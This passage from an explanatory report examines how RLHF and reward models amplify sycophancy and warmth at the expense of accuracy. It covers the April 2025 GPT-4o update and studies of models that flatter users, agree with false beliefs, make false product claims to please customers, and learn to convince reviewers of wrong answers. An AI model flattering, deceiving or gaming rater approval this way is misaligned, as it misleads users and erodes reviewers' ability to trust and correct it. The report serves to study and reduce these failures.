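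LLM judges may also favour flattery without any such rubric. In a comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues, judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chose the flattering version of a response in about 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But a developer who replaced human raters with those judges to save money would have added sycophancy that the raters had not asked for.

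### Telling the sources apart

If a reward model's preference comes from its raters, new raters should show the same preference when they judge responses that differ only in the preferred feature. They do for lists but not for jargon. Overgeneralisation is therefore the likelier explanation for the jargon preference, though pretraining could also contribute, since all four reward models in that comparison began as Gemma or Llama. Researchers can detect the influence of pretraining by training reward models on the same choices from different pretrained models, as Christian and colleagues did.

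*One Bias After Another* allows a rough comparison of this kind for sycophancy. Skywork trained its Llama version and its larger Qwen version the same way, and the two versions favoured a user's wrong answer at similar rates, 31% and 24%. The Allen Institute's model started from a Llama model of the same size and generation as Skywork's but was trained differently, and its rate was 58%. Training thus seems to have mattered more than the starting model. But this compares only three models, and the two developers' methods differed in more than the raters' choices.

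The tests of length also show how much the training data matters. The older DeBERTa model did no better than chance at choosing the correct solution to an arithmetic problem over a wrong one when the correct solution was short, but chose it 84% of the time when the researchers made it longer. Developers of newer reward models had selected their data to remove this preference for length, and some overcorrected. The Allen Institute's model chose the correct solution 81% of the time when it was short but only 56% when it was long. Selecting data to remove a preference for confidence or warmth could overcorrect in the same way.

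Reward models' penalties for hedging seem much larger than raters' slight preference for plain answers would explain, so pretraining text, example answers and preference data may all contribute. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) discusses biases related to expressions of uncertainty in all three. Nobody has measured how much each adds to the penalty.

Some preferences are hard to trace to a single source. *One Bias After Another* measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models' writing, relative to the other models. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to particular writing styles. The correlations between typicality and score averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A reward model might favour a style because it began as a model that writes that way, or because responses in that style were often preferred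 in its training data.

The source of a reward model's preference determines what a developer should change. More careful raters would not remove the reward for jargon, because people already dislike jargon when they see it on its own. To measure how much each source contributes, researchers could collect raters' choices between answers that differ only in warmth or confidence, then use those choices to train reward models built from several different starting models. New raters and the reward models would then judge the same test pairs.

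## How training enlarges a small preference

Training can turn a slight difference in a reward model's scores, which users never see, into a strong tendency in the policy's answers, which they do see.

### From 55% to 88%

Suppose two answers about grapefruit juice are equally correct, but one is warmer, and raters choose the warmer one 55% of the time. That is close to the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any single trait. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20 points. If training reaches its ideal solution, it multiplies the policy's odds of giving the warmer answer by exp(0.20 × β), where β is the optimisation strength.

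| β | Odds multiplied by | Warmer answer, if the policy began at 50% | Warmer answer, if it began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 20 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

At β = 1, a policy that began by giving the warmer answer 50% of the time ends up giving it 55% of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred it. At β = 10, it gives the warmer answer 88% of the time. Training maximises reward, and nothing in the formula makes it stop when the policy reaches the raters' rate.

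The example assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that training reaches the ideal solution, and that the answers differ only in warmth. The value β = 10 is an illustration and doesn't describe any particular chatbot.

Training enlarges good preferences too. If raters recognise that a warm answer is wrong and choose the flat, correct one 73% of the time, the correct answer leads by 1 point, and at β = 10 the wrong one almost disappears. But training can favour the wrong answer when raters can barely tell the difference. Suppose few raters know any pharmacology, so they choose a correct answer over an equally warm wrong one only 52% of the time. Correctness is then worth 0.08 points and warmth 0.20. If the two simply add up, the warm wrong answer leads the flat correct one by 0.12 points, and at β = 10 its share rises from 50% to 77%.

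Choosing the best of N responses can enlarge a preference even faster, because it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a model writes four answers that differ only in warmth, and each has an even chance of being warm. The highest-scoring answer will be warm unless all four are flat, so users see a warm answer 94% of the time, whether warmth adds 0.20 points to the score or 2. In practice, answers also differ in other ways, which can outweigh a small bonus for warmth.

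### When agreement with a mistake becomes more common

Real responses don't fall into two kinds with one score each. Some flattering answers are clever and some are crude, and corrections vary as much. Shapira and colleagues work out what happens in this more general case. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing with it. Among the agreeing responses, let M₁ be the average of exp(β × reward), and let M₀ be the same average among the responses that correct the user. Training then changes the probability of agreement by:

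p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / (p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀)

Agreement on that prompt therefore becomes more common exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀. Over a set of prompts, sycophancy rises when the average of these changes is positive. The formula is a special case of a theorem that any behaviour becomes more common when it has a positive covariance with exp(β × reward) among the starting model's responses. As a check, the warmth example has p = 0.5, M₁ = 7.4 and M₀ = 1, so the formula gives an increase of 0.38, from 50% to 88%.

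The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the starting model gives each kind of answer half the time, and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind. A model that reliably corrects a particular mistake, whatever the user believes, therefore has some protection against a slightly biased reward.

When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so agreement rises if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than corrections. This difference in averages is easy to measure, but it can wrongly predict the effect of stronger training. Suppose all corrections score the same, and 90% of agreeing responses are polished enough to beat a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are so crude that they lose 99% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 points lower than the corrections' because the crude ones score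 so badly. Very weak training would therefore make agreement slightly rarer. At β = 10, training would remove the crude flattery and keep the polished kind, and a policy that began at 50% agreement would agree 98% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreeing with a user earns a higher reward than correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so these reward models did not generally favour agreement.

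The measured gap also predicted the effect of choosing the best of N responses. As N grew, sycophancy became more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. A model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user probably produced more encouraging answers with fewer hedges, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. A reward model that gives higher scores to an assured tone would then appear to reward agreement. Some of the questions also had no wrong answer to agree with. In one, the user asked the model for its favourite colour and suggested blue.

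The theory describes perfect training on unlimited data. Real training may change a model less, as it did in the small models Yang and colleagues tested.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained models for warmth directly, without using raters' choices. Their results can therefore show how warmth affects accuracy and sycophancy, but not whether raters' choices make models warmer. They mention a preference among raters for warmth over correctness only as one possible reason for these effects.

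The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 responses in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o and four open models with about 8 to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

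The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average in the main analysis is 7.4.

The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

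| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one of the paper's examples, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model explains that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness did not reliably change the gap between the two models, so sadness seems to matter more than emotion in general.

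Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether something other than warmth explained the increase in errors. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The most important check used the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Three models trained on these did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

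The comparison with the cold version is inconclusive, because concise rewrites may themselves help a model answer accurately. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) compared warm rewrites with the original responses. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version of 15,870 conversations from the same source. On average, training on the original responses lowered accuracy by 7 points on misconceptions, 7 on general knowledge and 5 on medicine. Training on the warm rewrites lowered it by 6, 7 and 5 points, respectively.

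For small models, then, most of the damage seems to come from training on the conversations themselves. Shi and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between long chats and short factual tests. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the cold style only on larger models, where it did little harm, so both results could be right. Training larger models on the unaltered responses would show whether warm rewriting harms them or cold rewriting protects them.

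Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments suggests that warmth does some harm by itself. They trained the same three models on 4,803 examples closer to the test questions, all with warm answers. Factual accuracy barely changed, but all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. When the tone instead varied with the subject, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20.

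Shi and colleagues also tried rewarding empathy, which is closer to how a rater's preference would influence a chatbot. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using a language model to score each response, mainly on how well it understood and addressed the user's feelings and partly on whether it seemed accurate. Ratings of the trained model's counselling answers rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its score for general knowledge fell from 35% to 29%, and its score for sticking to its stated beliefs fell from 26% to 20%. Most other scores hardly moved. This was a single run with one model and an AI judge, so it shows only that rewarding empathy can cause such declines.

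The link between warmth and compliance may not be fixed. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training that made several models both warmer and safer. The link may arise because some models internally represent warmth and compliance along similar directions, so ordinary training for warmth strengthens both, but the evidence for this is exploratory.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

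ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic in April 2025, after OpenAI changed how it used people's feedback. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, reached users on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

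Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a frank one. At β = 10, a policy that began by giving each answer half the time would end up giving the flattering one 12% of the time. If a new signal adds just 0.3 points for flattery, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher than the frank one, and training raises its share from 50% to 73% instead of lowering it.

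The company's standard evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and no test required for release measured it. The company gave the users' response more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

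The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and thumbs ratings were also part of the new training reward. If people approve of flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on both the training reward and the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it said it would also make sycophancy tests part of its release process, and that personality problems could block a launch even when trial results looked good.

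This is the closest real case to the worked example, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. The company made several changes at once, and it didn't disclose how much weight it gave each reward signal or release a version trained without the thumbs ratings. Its account supports the view that user feedback contributed, but can't show how much.

### Does training make a model indifferent to truth?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF builds this indifference into language models. Raters reward fluent, helpful and polite answers and mark down admissions of ignorance, so the model learns to sound as if it knows.

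In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asks for the time in Tokyo, and a chatbot with no access to a clock replies that it is 3:47 p.m. When the user challenges this, the chatbot apologises and admits that it can't know. DeVilling's argument doesn't require the model to have intentions or care about anything, because he places the indifference to truth in the reward. He says truth "carries no gradient" there, meaning that a more truthful answer earns no extra reward.

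DeVilling offers no new experiment, and the preference data contradict the strongest version of his claim. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers and Arena's voters both tended to favour correct answers, so truthful answers do get some reward, though they get the least when raters can't check them.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure the indifference. Their index compares what a model claims with the probability it assigns internally to the claim being true:

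index = 1 − |correlation between internal belief and explicit claim|

An honest model scores near 0 because its claims follow its beliefs. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because its claims are reliably the opposite of its beliefs. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1, which fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit.

The main experiment simulated a shop where a customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant may be told that the cheapest product has the feature, told that it doesn't, or given no information. The table shows how often a small Llama model claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction.

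| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model's claims moved away from its own internal estimates, and the index rose by 0.285, so the model had not simply become confused. Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of responses receiving the top rating after training. Misleading customers with selective true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, harmed their decisions nearly twice as much as before training.

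The trained model still wasn't wholly indifferent, because it didn't claim the feature equally often in all three rows. Before training, it was 76 percentage points more likely to claim a feature that was present than one that was missing. After training, the difference was 30 points. A bias toward saying yes describes this result at least as well as indifference does, though either would mislead a customer.

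A weak preference can produce such a change. When the assistant had no information, the odds of a false assurance grew about 21-fold. The formula for the ideal policy predicts that at β = 10, this growth would occur if a reassuring answer won about 58% of comparisons. The real preference may have been much stronger, since customers want to hear yes and can't check the answer.

The shop was also designed to put honesty at a disadvantage. On other tasks, including political questions, the trained models' use of empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, misleading truths and unverified claims increased by about 4 to 10 points, compared with 27 to 58 in the shop. These counts come from an LLM judge, and people who labeled the same kinds of statement agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. The rates in the table are more reliable because they depend on whether the assistant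 claimed a specific feature.

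## How the same habits affect people who check AI work

A rater compares two answers, whereas a reviewer, meaning someone who uses an AI's work, usually has a single piece to judge, such as a contract summary, and must accept, check or reject it. Reviewers have a stronger reason than most raters to care about the outcome, because a missed error may lose them money or a client. But they read the same assured, friendly prose and also have to decide before they know the outcome.

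### When a check is worth making

Suppose checking a contract summary takes £40 worth of a lawyer's time, and relying on a wrong summary would cost £1,000. If the check always finds the error, it pays for itself whenever the chance of an error is above 4%. A lawyer who puts the chance at 6% should therefore check. If an assured tone lowers that estimate to 3%, the lawyer will accept the summary unchecked. An assured tone can therefore change what a reviewer does even if it changes the reviewer's beliefs only slightly.

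Checks are worth less to a reviewer who knows less than the system, because they catch fewer errors. A check is worth making when:

chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × cost of an error > cost of the check

If the lawyer is new to this area of law and would catch only 40% of errors, the check is worth its cost only when the chance of an error is above 10%. Checks on harder work tend to be more expensive and less effective, so reviewers have more reason to judge by appearances.

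*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish misuse of automation, which means relying on it too much, from disuse, which often follows false alarms. Predictions 2 and 5 suggest that the same reviewer could do one and then the other. If displays of good character hide errors (Prediction 2), reviewers will accept assured, considerate work too easily. If people penalize blatant errors more than hidden ones (Prediction 5), the first blatant error may then lead those reviewers to rely too little on a system that is usually right. However, person-like wording may lead people to forgive a considerate assistant for an error that would end their trust in a blunt one (Prediction 4).

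### More correct or only more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval improves a model's work or only makes it more convincing. The study used two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Reviewers judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

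For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They saw the model's choice, its argument and the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

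Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but reviewers approved more of their answers. The reading task appears twice in the table because the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on Arena's votes. To calculate the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted, they used questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

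| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Reviewers' decisions that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Tossing a coin would produce wrong decisions 50% of the time, so in one case the reviewers did worse than chance.

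The reading results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported that the reward models never saw the passage during training, so they could reward a plausible argument but not a correct answer. The model being trained saw only the start of each passage, and the researchers estimated that 86–88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to choose correctly. When they gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

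They repeated only that setting and didn't rerun the human study. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, since roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. A tight limit on output length may also have encouraged dense programs that are hard to review.

Wen's results therefore show what can happen when training rewards persuasion and can't reward correctness, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. Chandna and colleagues accept the general worry and say it has already come true in products trained on users' feedback. In a simulated shop that Liang and colleagues studied in 2025, the trained assistant often claimed that a product had a feature even after being told that it didn't, so missing information can't explain those false claims.

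### A warm chatbot and a search button

Reviewers can often look things up, which should limit the harm from a convincing error. *The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with access to a chatbot that was right on three of them. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot sometimes chose the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

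Half the participants, roughly, had a neutral chatbot. The others had a warm one, which gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The researchers had three hypotheses:

- Access to fact-checking would not stop people from relying on the chatbot too much or too little.
- People's existing attitudes to chatbots would shape whether they checked.
- Warmth would make people agree with the chatbot more, and so rely on it too much.

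The results supported the first two. Checking was mostly a personal habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, though they reported their trust after the task, which may have influenced it. Warmth had no reliable effect on whether people checked.

The researchers accepted the third hypothesis only in part. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. Someone who would accept the neutral chatbot's error half the time would accept the warm chatbot's about 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 80%. Agreement with correct answers rose almost as much, with the odds multiplied by 1.9 compared with 2.1 for wrong answers, but that increase was not statistically reliable (p = .057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people agree with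 the chatbot more in general, which harms them only when it is wrong.

This supports Prediction 2 less strongly than the main result suggests. Warmth didn't reliably reduce the number of correct answers people gave when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because those who rejected its answer could still choose either of two other wrong options. The two chatbots also differed less in warmth than the researchers intended. Participants rated even the neutral one 4.8 out of 7, and the warm one 5.7.

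### Translations that read well

Seeing the evidence doesn't help a reviewer who can't use it. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 English speakers a text and what they said was a machine translation of it into Chinese and back. Some people read simple stories and others read passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. In one version of the supposed translation, ChatGPT had rewritten the text to make it easy to read. In the other, a researcher had restored content that the rewrite had simplified or dropped.

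Participants saw the source beside the translation and rated the translation's overall quality against it. The third column shows how many of the two texts' distinct content words appeared in both.

| Source | Version | Shared content words | Quality rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story | Readable | 38% | 5.27 |
| Simple story | Faithful | 71% | 5.85 |
| *Meditations* | Readable | 14% | 5.21 |
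| *Meditations* | Faithful | 45% | 5.23 |

Readers of the simple stories gave the faithful version higher ratings and found the system more intelligent and trustworthy. Readers of the *Meditations* rated the two versions almost the same, although the readable one had lost far more of the original. The faithful version also scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, which suggests that the readable one had lost meaning as well as changed the words.

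Neither group reliably preferred the less faithful translation. The danger is that ratings of difficult texts may not reflect accuracy at all. The researchers collected ratings of the two versions in separate periods instead of assigning versions at random, and the hard texts differed from the easy ones in age, subject and length as well as difficulty. The result fits the effort that checking takes, since comparing two versions of a Stoic argument takes longer than comparing two versions of a children's story.

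### Too much trust, then too little

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how trust changes with experience. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of these questions, one at a time, with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. The chatbot was right on all of the first four questions for some participants and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

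The table shows how many participants switched to the chatbot's answer on the fifth question. In the first two experiments this was a question they had felt unsure about, and in the third it was one they had answered correctly with about 95% confidence.

| Fifth question | Learned the correct answer each time | Chatbot had been right | Chatbot had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
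| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

When nobody told participants the correct answers, the chatbot's record didn't reliably affect whether they followed its advice. In the second experiment, participants whose chatbot had made more errors reported more errors afterwards, but they had followed its advice anyway. Even those who had just watched it fail four times in a row switched to its answer 61% of the time when they were unsure, although there were only two options and its record was a good reason to choose the other one.

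Much of the chatbot's influence came from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, it won over 42% of participants when they could talk to it, but 17% when it only stated its answer. The chatbot's arguments may explain much of the difference, but Jones and colleagues also found that flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with success.

These results strongly support the first half of the double failure. They can't test the second half, because nobody can have too little trust in an adviser that is always wrong. A fourth experiment comes closer to testing it. It compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and some advisers of each kind were right only half the time. Participants weren't told which kind they had, but 94% of those with GPT-5 identified it as an AI.

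Among participants whose adviser had this mixed record, 74% sided with GPT-5 the first time it disagreed with them, and 55% did so the last time. For human advisers, the figures were 50% and 45%. Trust in the AI seems to have fallen further, as expected from research on algorithm aversion, but it started higher and never fell below trust in a person with the same record. The comparison is rough because the first and last disagreements didn't involve all the same people, the researchers didn't test this difference directly, and GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'.

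Some people report sharp losses of trust. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants said that encountering facts invented by chatbots had greatly reduced their trust, 20% said it had reduced it slightly and 49% said it hadn't changed. Some seem to have lost trust during the survey, after reading a single example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". But these are self-reported feelings, and someone who trusts a chatbot less may still accept its next answer.

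Two experiments described earlier measured behaviour over a longer series of decisions, with conflicting results. Players in Zhou and colleagues' game about capital cities showed something like both failures, while Leffrang and colleagues didn't find the expected aversion. None of these experiments planted one blatant error in otherwise good work and followed the same reviewers before and after it.

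How far trust should fall after an error depends on what the reviewer knew beforehand. A reviewer who has carefully checked 40 reports and found errors in two has seen an error rate of 5%. A blatant error in the next report raises it to about 7%, which is hardly a reason to stop using the system. For a reviewer who accepted all 40 unchecked, the same error is the first real evidence about the system's accuracy, and it suggests that the earlier reports may contain errors too. Checking too little can therefore lead to a sharp loss of trust, which may be reasonable at that point.

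A considerate manner could delay that response. *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it seemed more human, as Prediction 4 would suggest. Reviewers who judge errors by the intentions behind them will also often have to guess at those intentions. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong chatbot had made honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them, although only the second was true.

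### What makes reviewers attend to the result

Paying reviewers to be right doesn't seem to be enough to prevent mistakes. In the reading task, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, and reviewers used the full three minutes. In the programming task, reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

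With more time and better tools, the reviewers could have avoided these mistakes. The official answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. The official verdict on each program came from an average of 34 tests, so a reviewer who ran all of them would, by definition, have made no mistakes. The reviewers' errors therefore reflect the conditions of the review at least as much as any fixed tendency to be swayed by a convincing argument.

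In *The Decision to Verify*, people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because they were looking for support for the answer they had already seen. People who tended to consult a second AI source did better. Those who knew more about chatbots and AI also did better when the chatbot was wrong. They didn't check more often, so they may have been better at weighing what they found.

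Knowing the subject can make people much better at judging AI answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people with a secondary education judged an AI's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. When they saw only the answer, those who said they immediately knew the solution judged it correctly 80% of the time. Those who couldn't solve the problem were right 47% of the time, about the same as guessing.

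People who claimed to know the solution also had to write it down before they saw the AI's answer. This may have helped too, since *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which deciding first made people less likely to overrely on an AI. It also cites findings that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking an answer easier than solving the problem from scratch, but can increase it otherwise.

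Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation, with 25 people in each group. An argument for the AI's answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 74% and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer raised acceptance of correct answers to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 47%. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so either change in how often people accepted them could be due to chance.

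## Ways to make ratings and rewards track outcomes

Developers can correct a bias when raters compare responses, when the comparisons become training data, or when the reward model scores a response. An early correction helps every step after it, but it can't remove a preference that enters later, such as one the reward model carries over from pretraining.

### At the rating

The simplest correction is to remove the difference in tone before anyone votes. A language model could rewrite both answers about grapefruit juice in the same flat style. Suppose none of the raters knows which answer is right, and 73% would pick the kind but wrong one. With the tones matched, they can only guess, so the wrong answer's lead of about 1 point shrinks to zero. Adding a few raters who know the answer can then decide the result.

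Rewriting an answer can change its content as well as its tone, and may delete hedges that carry information. A reward model trained only on flat answers would score kindness based on whatever it learned in pretraining.

Raters could instead give one score for accuracy and another for manner. Separate scores aren't enough if raters read the same text for both. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, one group only marked errors, and still marked very few in the assertive answers. A developer could have one group check the accuracy of a version rewritten in a flat tone and another rate the manner of the original. Someone must then decide how much kindness makes up for one factual error, but that decision is at least visible, whereas raters who give only an overall preference each decide for themselves.

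Raters who can recognise errors would help more. Suppose that everyone who notices the error about grapefruit juice chooses the correct answer, and 73% of the rest choose the kind but wrong one. The correct answer then gets a majority only if more than about 32% of raters notice the error. The wrong answer gets 58% of the votes if 20% notice, and 15% if 80% notice.

Experts cost more, and style still influences them. In one dataset, they preferred longer responses only slightly less than non-experts did. Search tools and AI assistants can help raters check more, but an assistant that scores flattering responses higher, as several LLM judges did, would steer raters toward the same mistakes.

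Developers can also change the rater's role, for example by having outsiders rate responses given to someone else. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative rater pools and sampling designed for diversity, because the preference for agreement nearly vanished in the dataset that used them. That dataset differed from the others in several ways, so the effect of the rater's role alone is unknown. Outsiders may also be worse judges of some things. A stranger can judge more impartially whether a man should have gone to his brother's wedding, but can't know whether the response comforted him.

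### Rating after the consequences

A rater who scores advice straight after reading it has to predict where it will lead, and the advice itself influences the prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a higher score by making people too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed letting raters see the consequences first. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and the method has four steps:

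1. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. A language model simulates the result, for example whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
3. A rater compares two such conversations with the results in view.
4. The developer trains the assistant on these comparisons in the usual way.

The language model in the second step can work without seeing the conversation, so the assistant can't improve the simulated result by praising the television.

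The main test used a simulated shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, with a language model as the rater. A customer who bought an unsuitable product scored −1, and one who bought nothing scored 0. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67. After training on immediate ratings, a small Llama model received almost perfect ratings (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1), but its customers averaged −0.71. When trained on hindsight ratings instead, the model received lower ratings (0.41), but its customers averaged +0.18.

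Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop using prewritten answers from one of two trained models. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
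| Satisfaction after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned products | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen no difference between the models.

How far ahead does the simulation have to run? If each step's consequences count γ times as much as those of the step before, stopping after N steps misjudges the difference between two assistants by at most:

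γ^(N+1) × (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for ordinary immediate feedback (N = 0), 1.1 after 20 steps, and 0.05 after 50.

The bound assumes that the rater sees what would really happen. A simulator that is wrong about the world gives the assistant no reason to mislead anyone, but it can't supply missing knowledge. If its model of the world omits the interaction between grapefruit juice and simvastatin, it will simulate a healthy patient, and a wrong answer about combining them will look fine. A weaker simulator did little harm in the shop, where the small Llama model's customers still averaged +0.12 when it simulated the results itself. But a shop has a short list of features, and each purchase has a single, immediate result. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

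The benefits also carried over unevenly to other tasks. On a general test of trustworthiness, hindsight training raised a model's average accuracy on questions about invented facts from 44% to 50%. A measure of how much its answers shifted with the user's preferences fell only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

Hindsight could also bias ratings. Hidalgo and colleagues found that people forgive machines less than humans for accidents, so a rater who sees a bad result may mark down sound advice that failed by chance. Showing raters several simulated results for each decision should reduce this bias.

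### In the training data

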